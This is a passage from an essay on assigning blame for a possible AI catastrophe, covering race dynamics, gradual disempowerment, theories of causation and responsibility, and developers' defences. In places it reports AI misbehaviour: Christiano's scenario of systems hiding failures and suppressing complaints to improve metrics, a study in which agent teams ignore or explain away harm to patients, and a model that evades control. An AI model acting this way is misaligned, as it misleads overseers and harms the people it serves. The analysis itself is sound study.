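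The race story spreads the causes of a catastrophe less than it seems to. All the teams add to the pressure, but each sets its own level of safety, and in the model it does so knowing the risk. One team then builds the AI that causes the disaster. Campaigners could accuse that team of a specific act, releasing a powerful system after cutting precautions to win, and the losers of trying to do the same. They would still have to answer the excuse that somebody else would have won.

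### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any one system escaping. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. If AI takes over most of the work, that dependence ends. The chain runs roughly as follows:

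1. Companies hand work and then decisions to AI systems, because competitors who do so are faster and cheaper.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. People have less to spend, and it no longer matters much if they strike.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers, so they have less reason to keep citizens educated or content. Oil-rich states that hardly tax their people already show something of this pattern.
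4. Governments automate their offices, police and armies, partly for fear of falling behind other states. This removes the officers who might have refused to fire on a crowd.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to lobby for more automation, and eventually people have too little money or power to reverse any of it. In the worst case they cannot afford food.

Every step involves human choices, millions of them in total. A manager buys software, an investor backs the more automated of two firms, and a minister approves a cheaper way to process tax returns. Most people today would call such choices sensible. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the process needs no deliberate scheme or power grab, and those who go along with it will eventually replace those who resist.

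Even people who try to help may contribute to a catastrophe. A government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income relieves poverty, but it also leaves citizens dependent for their living on a state that no longer depends on them.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told an earlier version of this story in *What failure looks like* (2019), where the trouble starts with goals that are easy to measure. A police force may want less crime, but its AI systems learn from what it can count, such as complaints and how safe people report feeling. In time the systems improve those numbers by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Similar things happen in companies and legislatures, while people go on getting richer. Thoughtful observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, and most people may never agree that it is. A campaigner in that world would have neither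 an event to protest about nor a person to accuse.

The second premise is most convincing here. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by intent and by the number of agents involved, likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent. The story could still include ordinary wrongdoing. A company might lie to legislators about its products, as tobacco companies did, or a government might use automated police to crush a peaceful protest. Campaigners could rightly condemn both without a new theory of blame, but the lawful purchases that make up most of the chain would continue.

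Kasirzadeh calls her alternative to decisive risk "accumulative" risk. It also builds up slowly but ends abruptly. Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack, from which a more resilient society might have recovered, hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

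One of the most diffuse stories in the literature still includes a criminal, because somebody launched that cyberattack. If investigators caught the attackers, the public would surely blame them for everything, and hardly anyone would ask who had made the world so fragile.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios, points out that such accounts commonly assume AI will keep improving without interruption. This assumption matters for blame because AI progress, unlike Gamson's rain, continues only while companies pay for it and governments allow it. Part of the causal chain also involves relatively few actors, since far fewer companies build the most capable models than buy them.

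### Many systems at once

One afternoon in 2010, trading algorithms from many firms reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell use this "flash crash" as their real-world example of Type 1 harm, and they worry that a faster and more widespread version might not be reversible.

Their main fictional example is the "production web". Companies buy software that automates management. The most automated companies prefer to deal with each other because people are slow, and soon these companies can mine, build and trade without any human customers or staff. People notice that something is wrong but cannot agree on when or how much to slow down. By the time they agree, they depend on these companies for basic needs, and the companies are using up the farmland, the drinking water and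 even the oxygen.

Critch had told several versions of the story two years earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021). In one version the software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first, but everyone dies either way. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of them, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the result hardly depends on who takes which step. On this view, shutting down one AI company would not be enough to prevent the disaster, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all AI companies compete.

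That would hurt a campaign built around accusing one company. But some disasters involving several systems have only a few culprits. In Critch's "flash war", two countries each set up a system to detect an attack and retaliate by annihilating the enemy. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. No one wanted the war, but only two governments are to blame, and both had chosen to threaten annihilation based on a machine's judgment.

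Researchers now have some experimental evidence on how harm can arise within a group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, which pushed the average above $1,000, so the agents had to weigh deaths against money.

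The teams usually let more patients die. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the two weakest.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software as a whole, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own piece of the program. When they saw a problem elsewhere, they were more likely than a lone agent to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the average gap between single agents and teams.

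The explanation worked less well for a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. There the teams did 3 to 17 points worse, but the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models also came from one company, so it is too early to assume the result holds for AI teams in general.

The most reliable way to make the teams safer was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the project manager write down the safety requirements before assigning work. Reviewing each other's work and using a group chat did not reliably help.

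Srinivasan and colleagues call their finding diffusion of responsibility, but it differs from Critch and Russell's Type 1. All nine agents worked for the same operator, who is easy to identify and could have appointed a safety lead at the start. If a hospital's agent team killed patients in this way, a person would have chosen how to set up the team, even though no agent would have chosen the result. Nobody sets up a whole economy that way, and only governments could come close to appointing a safety lead for it.

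Unclear responsibility can also make a disaster more likely. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) warn in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that developers lose one of their reasons to be careful if they expect no one to go to prison for a crime that results from an algorithm's decisions.

### Which scenarios have a culprit

| Scenario | Contributors | Intent | Clearest wrongful act |
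|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | One attacker or state, and whoever supplied the model | The attacker means to kill | The attack |
| One misaligned system | One company | No harm intended, though the company may know of the danger | Releasing the system despite warnings |
| A race that erodes safety | A few companies | No harm intended, but each accepts more risk to win | Cutting precautions and releasing the result |
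| Gradual loss of human influence | Millions of managers, investors, officials and customers | None, and few foresee the outcome | None that explains the outcome |
| Many interacting systems | Anything from one operator to thousands of companies | Usually none | Putting systems to work without checking how they behave together |

The second premise is false of deliberate misuse and only half true of a single misaligned system. It is right that several companies create the pressure in the race, but wrong that nobody does anything wrong. Only gradual loss of influence and the larger kind of multi-system failure fit the premise well, and nobody knows how much of the total risk these two make up.

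The scenarios can also overlap. A race may lead a company to release a misaligned system, and that system may do most of its damage in an economy that has already handed over too much to machines. Campaigners could then truthfully describe the same disaster as one company's reckless decision or as the result of decades of competition, though only the first description includes someone they can accuse.

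## How much does one developer contribute?

A company may have helped cause a catastrophe even if the catastrophe would have happened without it. An accused company may say in its defense that the catastrophe would have happened anyway, and this could well be true if several companies were building similar systems.

### Two fires and one house

The usual test of causation in law and philosophy is the but-for test, under which one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. If a pedestrian would be alive but for a drunk driver, the driver caused the death.

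The but-for test fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two people separately light fires, each big enough to destroy a house, and the fires merge and burn it down. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, point out that the test then counts neither fire as a cause, because the house would have burned down even if one of them had been missing. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

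The test also fails if the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. The first fire did the damage, but the house would have burned down without it a little later.

This second version closely resembles a race to build a superintelligence. If the winner loses control of its system and causes a disaster, its rivals' unfinished systems are like the fire that arrived too late. The winner caused the disaster and its rivals did not, even though they might have caused a similar one within months.

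Some defenders of the but-for test try to save it by describing the outcome in more detail. They argue that with only one fire, the debris would have fallen in a slightly different pattern, so both fires were necessary for this exact result. Wright and Puppe object that this can turn anything into a cause. If we describe an injury as an injury to a person wearing a hat, the hat becomes one of the causes.

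### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Wright had proposed a replacement in 1985, as *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts, building on work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie. On this view a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. The test has three steps:

1. List the relevant things that actually happened.
2. Find a set of them that was enough to produce the outcome.
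3. Take the suspected cause out of the set. If the rest is no longer enough, the suspect was a cause.

For the merged fires, one sufficient set contains the first fire, a house, oxygen, the right wind and a lack of rain. Without the first fire, the rest of that set would not have been enough to burn the house down, so the first fire was a cause. The second fire was also a cause, because it is necessary to its own sufficient set. A fire that arrives after the house has burned down is not a cause, because its set would have to include a house that was still standing.

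In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) reports that academics generally accept the test, and that courts increasingly do so once they know about it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014) complains that nobody has properly defined "sufficient". In one of his examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poison and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern asks where such additions would stop, and whether the set should also include the conditions that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. This is a serious difficulty in the case of AI, because nobody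 knows what would be sufficient for a catastrophe.

Halpern also discusses contributions of different sizes. In one example, one polluter discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. The larger discharge was clearly a cause. In Halpern's view, the smaller one was also a cause if the first polluter could have discharged less. Had the first polluter released only 4 units, the second polluter's 13 would have made the difference. But if the first polluter could release only 15 units or nothing, the second was not a cause. Companies that sell AI systems can usually sell more or fewer of them, so a medium-sized supplier could count as a cause of a gradual loss of human influence even if a larger supplier would have been enough to cause it alone.

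Whether people call something a cause also depends on what they regard as normal. Every house fire needs oxygen, but nobody lists oxygen as the cause, because it is always there. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. If the belt fell short of the legal standard, people may call it a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, they blame the circumstances. Similarly, if every AI company releases models after a few weeks of testing, people might not see short testing as a cause of a catastrophe until a norm requires longer testing. Campaigners may therefore find it easier to identify a culprit once they have established a norm.

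### From 11–0 to five developers

The NESS test determines only whether something was a cause, so a catastrophe with a thousand contributors may have a thousand causes. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure each actor's degree of responsibility. They count the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on what that actor did. If this number is *k*, the actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). An actor who was not a cause scores 0.

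In their main example, Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0. If one voter had switched sides, Mr. B would still have won. But if five others had already switched, the vote would have been 6–5, and any one of Mr. B's remaining supporters could have changed the result. So *k* is 5, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual vote had been 6–5, *k* would be 0 and each of Mr. B's six voters would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

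Chockler and Halpern remark that people call the cause of an 11–0 election win somewhat "diffuse", and their formula measures how diffuse it is. In a 1001–0 win, each voter's score drops to 1/501.

Now suppose that five developers each build a dangerous system and a disaster follows. Their scores depend on how many of the systems were needed to cause it. If one was enough, a developer becomes decisive only if the other four had not built theirs, so *k* is 4. If three were needed, a developer becomes decisive if two of the other four had not built theirs, so *k* is 2.

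| What the disaster required | *k* | Score for each | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five developers | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Any three of the five | 2 | 1/3 | 1⅔ |
| All five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| A chip maker, a cloud provider and a developer, all three | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The scores need not add up to one, because they are not shares of a total. A score of 1/5 means that four other things would have had to change before the company could have prevented the deaths, not that the company caused a fifth of them. A court that splits damages by market share needs portions that add up to the whole, so it could not simply use these scores. Ordinary judgments of responsibility do not add up to one either, as Teigen and Brun found when they asked people to divide responsibility among more than two parties.

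In the combined case, any one of the five developers is enough for a disaster, but all of them depend on the same chip maker. The chip maker then scores 1 and each developer only 1/5, although the chip maker may know much less about the danger. These scores are useful for deciding where to intervene, but they would be absurd as a measure of guilt. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

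Size also has little effect on the formula's result. Halpern imagines one voter who controls 1,000 votes and can split them, and another who controls one. If both support the winner, the first scores 1 and the second still scores 1/2. The voters could have different weights, but then somebody has to choose the weights. For AI companies, that could mean a long argument over whether to count computing power, users or the capability of the best model.

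All these scores assume that everyone knows what happened. To deal with uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern average an actor's possible scores, weighted by how likely the actor thinks each one is. They call this average the degree of blame, though it is much narrower than culpability. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. AI companies are in a similar position before a catastrophe, because none of them knows whose system will fail.

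### "If we stop, others will do it"

A company could accept all of this, admit that it would be one of the causes of a disaster, and still argue that it should carry on. Its argument might go like this:

1. If we stop, another developer will build a similar system.
2. That system will be at least as dangerous as ours, and will arrive about as soon.
3. Our stopping will have no other important effects.
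4. So stopping will not make the outcome any better.
5. Carrying on is wrong only if stopping would make the outcome better.
6. So it is not wrong for us to carry on.

Steps 1 to 3 are predictions, and step 5 is a moral principle. The conclusion follows if all four are true.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover points out that the same argument would justify working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since someone else is always willing to do it. But he thinks the argument is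 very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, Glover accepts that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong, and mostly attacks the claim that the act makes no difference.

One mistake is to treat a tiny difference as no difference. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could detect that fraction. An election is different, because an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing.

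AI risk could resemble either case, depending on how dangerous the systems are. If, to use invented numbers, five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing human extinction, the combined risk is about 9.6%. If one stops and nobody replaces it, the risk falls to about 7.8%. This is close to the case of the bandits' beans, because each developer adds almost its full 2 percentage points. But if each developer has a 90% chance of causing extinction, one departure only lowers the total from 99.999% to 99.99%. So the more certain campaigners are that any such system would kill everyone, the less they can expect to reduce the risk by persuading a single company to stop.

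Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, tried a different answer by rejecting step 5. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, a developer could not defend itself by pointing out that four others were enough to cause the harm.

Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) returned to his example of two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. He thought he could explain what was wrong without appealing to what they did together. If neither man knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone. If they had agreed to shoot, each made the other more likely to do so. The remaining case is harder, because each man is certain the other will shoot and they have agreed on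 nothing. Parfit thought blame in that case may depend on their motives. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects his earlier view, and argues that the intentions of those who act determine whether such acts are wrong.

The case of the two men who agreed to shoot has a parallel in AI. Companies that announce ambitious plans may make their rivals more determined to keep up, even without an agreement. A company that helped create the race in this way cannot treat it as solely other people's doing.

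Parfit also compares two situations in which everyone would be better off if they all changed course. In a "flat valley", a person who changes course alone makes no difference. Trying does no harm, so a person who cares about consequences ought to try if there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same. On a "lower peak", a person who changes course alone makes things worse, and so needs to know what the others will do. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a situation is a lower peak if acting alone makes things even slightly worse.

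If a company's replacement would be exactly as dangerous, the company is in a flat valley, where stopping alone makes no difference, and it ought to stop in case others follow. To justify carrying on, it needs the stronger claim that its replacement would be worse. Campaigners cannot refute that claim by asking what would happen if everybody stopped. Glover gives the example of a country in a balance of terror that disarms because it would be best if all countries did. If it disarms alone, the others may destroy it.

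Step 3 is probably the weakest part of the argument. Glover points out that a scientist who turns down the weapons job can do useful research instead, make weapons work less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He admits that these effects may be too small to matter if the scientist is obscure and has a large family to support. Somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell would have far more influence. A frontier company is much more like Russell, because there are only a few such companies, and investors, governments and competitors all watch them.

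Small effects can also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer people buy it. If a leading AI company withdrew and said the work was too dangerous, some investors might leave the industry, which could make others nervous. A company that joins the race could start a spiral in the opposite direction.

### Replaceability in numbers

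The more completely rivals would replace a company's work, the less difference the company makes by stopping. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company could cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point by stopping if no rival replaced its work. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in the chance of losing them). If rivals offset 90% of the effect, the risk would fall by only a tenth of a point, but that would still save 8 million lives in expectation. So even a company that is 90% replaceable can have a very strong reason to stop.

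A company's departure can increase the risk if its replacement is more dangerous. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of causing extinction. If it leaves, there is a 90% chance that another company takes its place, and the newcomer has a 3% chance of causing extinction. The expected risk after the company leaves is 0.9 × 3%, or 2.7%. Leaving therefore raises the risk by 0.7 percentage points, which amounts to 56 million more expected deaths. By the same reasoning, a careful founder could claim to save 56 million lives by starting an AI company and taking a place that a riskier one would have filled.

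This result is fragile. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Risk if the company stays | Risk if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| The probability of a replacement is only 50% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The replacement is no riskier than the company | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| The company's own risk is really 3% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| The company's presence speeds up rivals, which adds one point | 3.0% | 2.7% |
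| The riskier company builds its system in either case | 4.9% | 3.0% |

Leaving is safer in every row but the first, and some of the changes that make it safer are quite small. The company only has to be wrong about its own risk by a little over 0.7 points, and nobody can measure the chance of extinction anywhere near that precisely. Its executives also have money and reputations at stake, so they are poorly placed to judge whether they are more careful than their competitors.

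The last two rows concern the assumption that the company occupies a place in the industry without affecting anyone else. A new developer may well affect others by showing investors that a technique works, training engineers who later join other companies, and giving competitors a reason to shorten their safety tests. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra team usually raises the risk for this last reason. If the company's presence adds more than 0.7 points to the risk from everyone else, the case for staying fails. And if the riskier company was going to build its system anyway, the careful one has not replaced it, so the world has two dangerous systems instead of one.

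The 90% probability of replacement can also change, because it applies only when one company leaves and the rules stay the same for everyone else. A government that applied the same limit to every developer in its territory would lower the probability, and an agreement among governments would lower it further. The countries that joined the ozone treaty did something similar when they restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In the example, leaving becomes the safer choice once the probability of replacement drops below two thirds.

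## When is a contributor to blame?

Whether a company is to blame for a catastrophe it helped cause depends on what its people knew, what else they could have done, and whether they had a good enough reason for their choice.

### Knowledge, control and a wrongful choice

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, set out three conditions for blame that most philosophers accept in some form. The wrongdoer must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They must have performed the act or caused its consequences. And they must have known, or should have known, that the act was wrong or its consequences unacceptable. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, add that the person must have had a real option to act differently, and must have failed to meet a moral duty or to show the care people owe one another.

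Someone who seems to meet these conditions may still have a defence. A justification means that the act was not wrong, as when someone breaks a promise to help a friend move because their mother needs urgent care. An excuse means that the act was wrong but the person is not to blame, perhaps because somebody forced them to do it. Small children are exempt from blame because they cannot yet respond properly to moral reasons. Porter and colleagues exempt AI systems too, arguing that these systems cannot choose to act otherwise.

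Lawyers also grade wrongdoers by their state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal law, has four grades. The examples here are invented.

| State of mind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the harm | A terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the harm without aiming at it | A company sells the terrorist a model, knowing of the plan, because it wants the money |
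| Recklessness | Being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and taking it anyway | An executive releases a model after testers warn that it evades control |
| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have | An executive releases a model without asking whether anyone has tested it |

Lawyers often treat both purpose and knowledge as intent. Almost nobody accuses frontier companies of intending a catastrophe, so the serious charges are recklessness and negligence, which differ in whether the person was aware of the risk.

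The public may not care much about that difference. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged a developer about equally whether it had ignored safety evaluation results for profit or had never run any evaluations. The public would probably still blame executives who avoided finding out how dangerous their model was, even if those executives escaped a charge of recklessness.

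### Many hands

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to what a government or company does that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" (quoted in Da Silva, *Responsibility Gaps*, 2024). Ibo van de Poel and colleagues, using climate change as their example, later described the problem as one where a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

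On 6 March 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in the English Channel, and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the ferry company's checking and management routines were very poor. Yet the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to justify a punishment the public might have thought fitting.

Sometimes somebody is gravely to blame, but there isn't enough evidence to establish who, and better records would solve the problem. In other cases many people are each slightly careless, and their carelessness adds up to a disaster. At an AI company, a tester might write a mild summary of an alarming result, a manager might shorten it, and a lawyer might approve the release because nobody has objected, all without the chief executive hearing about the result.

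Thompson argued that officials could still be personally responsible for their own part in what a government did, even when many people contributed. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman likewise denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people join in, because the presence of other wrongdoers is not an excuse. This is a good answer to an executive who uses colleagues' involvement as an excuse. It is less helpful in the case of the mild summary, where even full responsibility for a small lapse is not responsibility for mass murder.

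A company could reduce the problem by deciding in advance who must answer for a release. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, define a gap as a set of outcomes for which no agent is individually responsible. They prove that when everyone has perfect information, only what they call an elected dictatorship avoids such a gap. Real companies never have perfect information, but the result suggests that a release committee with no single decision-maker will have a gap.

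### Blaming the company itself

Campaigners could also blame the company as a whole. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, because it can reach decisions that none of its members would have made. In an example adapted from Pettit, a board of three directors will release a model if a majority agrees with each of three statements about it.

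| | The tests were thorough | The model passed them | The safeguards work | Would release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The board releases it |

Every director can truthfully say they thought the release was unsafe. List and Pettit would say the company can still be to blame, because it faced a moral choice, could weigh the evidence and controlled what it did. Pettit also worries that if people could not blame organisations, individuals would use them to escape blame.

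Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that List and Pettit infer how much blame is due from how bad the act or its consequences were. A terrible outcome may be an accident, or everyone involved may have a good excuse, and then no blame is left over for the company. They also don't think individuals can escape blame the way Pettit fears, since people who set up an organisation to do wrong for them are indirectly to blame for what it does. In the example, the directors might deserve blame for adopting a voting rule that could approve a release all of them opposed.

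Accounts of group agency must also cover companies that consist partly of AI systems. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox argues that a company such as Boeing can understand moral matters because its human members can. If AI systems replace many of those members, the company may still understand them, but it will be culpable for a particular action only if people played an appropriate part in bringing it about. A frontier company that let its models decide which models were safe to release might therefore be less culpable for the releases, though its directors could still be to blame for handing over the decision.

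None of this makes "the AI industry" a culprit. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (Rigley, 2022) summarises the philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs's argument that people connected only by their involvement with the same machine do not form a group that anyone can hold accountable. OpenAI has a board and can change its policy, but its chip suppliers, rivals and customers have no common procedure for making decisions.

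### Taking part knowingly

In *Complicity* (2000), the American philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a wrong if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. One of his cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where each bomber crew added little to a firestorm that would have happened without that crew. The crews knew what they were doing together, and Kutz thinks that is enough to make each member complicit.

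On this view, an engineer who helps train a model she believes is recklessly dangerous is complicit in its release, even if a colleague would have written the same code in her place.

One objection to Kutz's view is that it makes far too many people complicit. The cook in the company canteen knows what the company does and helps it run. Kutz can exclude most customers, who want help with an essay and don't intend to contribute to the next model, but it is harder to say why the cook is different from the engineer. The legal philosopher John Gardner objected more fundamentally that an accomplice must make some causal contribution to the wrong.

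Kutz's idea also works better within a company than between companies. The engineer and her managers share a project, whereas two companies in a race would each be glad if the other gave up.

### Machines that nobody can predict

Organisations were hard to blame long before they used AI. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines add a difficulty because their makers cannot, even in principle, predict everything the machines will do, and it would be unfair to hold the makers responsible for what they cannot predict. One of his examples is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer from microscope images. Its designers have taken great care to keep it from missing cancers but much less to keep it from wrongly diagnosing healthy people, who may then suffer considerable distress and expense.

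Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, and nobody can punish a machine. One could blame the officer who ordered its use, but Sparrow objected that officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He concluded that armies should not use such weapons. If he is right, an officer who uses one anyway has arguably done something wrong before it kills anybody, so we can blame the officer after all.

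Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make a similar argument. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but could have avoided driving drunk. Similarly, people can trace the harm done by a self-driving car to engineers who were negligent months earlier. If nobody was at fault earlier, the harm may have been an accident, like a crash caused by a careful driver dazzled by the sun. Such a case calls for sympathy and compensation, but no culprit is missing.

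They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So blame cannot be fitting when there is no one to blame. This may be right, but it depends on how a gap is defined. Da Silva instead defines it as a mismatch between the responsibility people strongly feel somebody should bear and the amount the leading theories can assign. That mismatch can exist even if the feeling is mistaken, and campaigners would still have to deal with it.

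Philosophers still disagree about whether AI leaves a gap in responsibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats the gap as real and proposes ways to hold an AI system itself accountable, or its owner if it has one. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), argues instead that there is more responsibility than we can easily deal with. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to walk away. Kiener thinks everyone who contributed to an AI accident, including testers, regulators and designers, must also answer for their part, however small.

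This would give campaigners many people to question but perhaps no one to condemn, since a contributor, like the lorry driver, may have done nothing wrong. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that because an AI system can bear no responsibility, all of it falls on the people who design, deploy and operate the system. That does not follow, because there may be less blame in total, as there is after a storm.

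*Closing the Responsibility Gap*, a 2025 paper, is more useful for judging frontier companies. It proposes that when nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should go mainly to people who had control earlier and expected to benefit personally. A company that trains a model for profit, knowing that it may not be able to control the result, meets both conditions. Expecting to make money is not a fault in itself, but it makes it harder for the company to blame bad luck if the risk it took leads to harm.

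Blame for AI failures may fall on the wrong person rather than vanish. In 2018 an Uber test car operating in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver was the only person held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they point to well-documented engineering failures and the company's poor safety culture. Public opinion may be able to correct this kind of mistake. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI*, participants judged the human user of an AI system less harshly when the story also included its developer.

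### "Nobody could have foreseen it"

Frontier developers can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe. The heads of three of them signed the Statement on AI Risk, which put extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

They can be to blame even if the warning was very general and they had no idea that this model would fail in this way, because it is enough to be aware of the kind of danger. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school can be to blame for hitting a child without having known which child would run into the road.

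A better reply is that the warning was about future, more capable systems, and that thorough tests gave good reason to think this model was safe. If that is true, the warning does not show that anyone was reckless, and the dispute is then about the tests. This defence is probably sound for many of the models companies have released so far. It gets weaker as models approach the abilities the warnings were about.

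Some executives may never have believed their own warnings. In *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (Salon), Galbraith (2026) sees plenty of reasons to be sceptical of Silicon Valley's predictions of doom. An executive who only wanted to make a product sound powerful was not knowingly risking human lives, and so was not reckless. But that executive would have to admit to misleading the public, and might still be negligent if a reasonable person in the same job would have taken the danger seriously.

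Holding warnings against the people who gave them encourages companies to keep quiet. Campaigners can reduce this problem by also asking what a developer should have known, because a company that says nothing about catastrophe has access to much the same research as one that talks about it constantly.

### "Competition left us no choice"

Duress and necessity are the law's two defences for people who act under pressure. Duress applies when someone commits a crime because of a threat. Under the Model Penal Code, the threat must be of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, and the defence fails if the accused recklessly got into a position where such threats were likely. English courts do not accept duress as a defence to murder.

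Competition between AI companies is nothing like this, because a rival threatens to take a company's customers, not to kill anyone. People have to accept bankruptcy if the alternative is to endanger strangers. A restaurant, for example, cannot serve spoiled meat just because the place next door is cheaper. The founders of frontier companies also chose to enter the race, often after they had begun to worry about where it might lead.

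Still, pressure can make a wrong less serious. A company that cuts precautions only because it fears losing, like the teams in the racing model, is less to blame than one that would cut them anyway. One way to tell them apart is by how they respond to a proposed law that would bind their rivals as well. A company that sincerely feels trapped should welcome such a law. If it lobbies against the law, it is helping to maintain the pressure to cut precautions.

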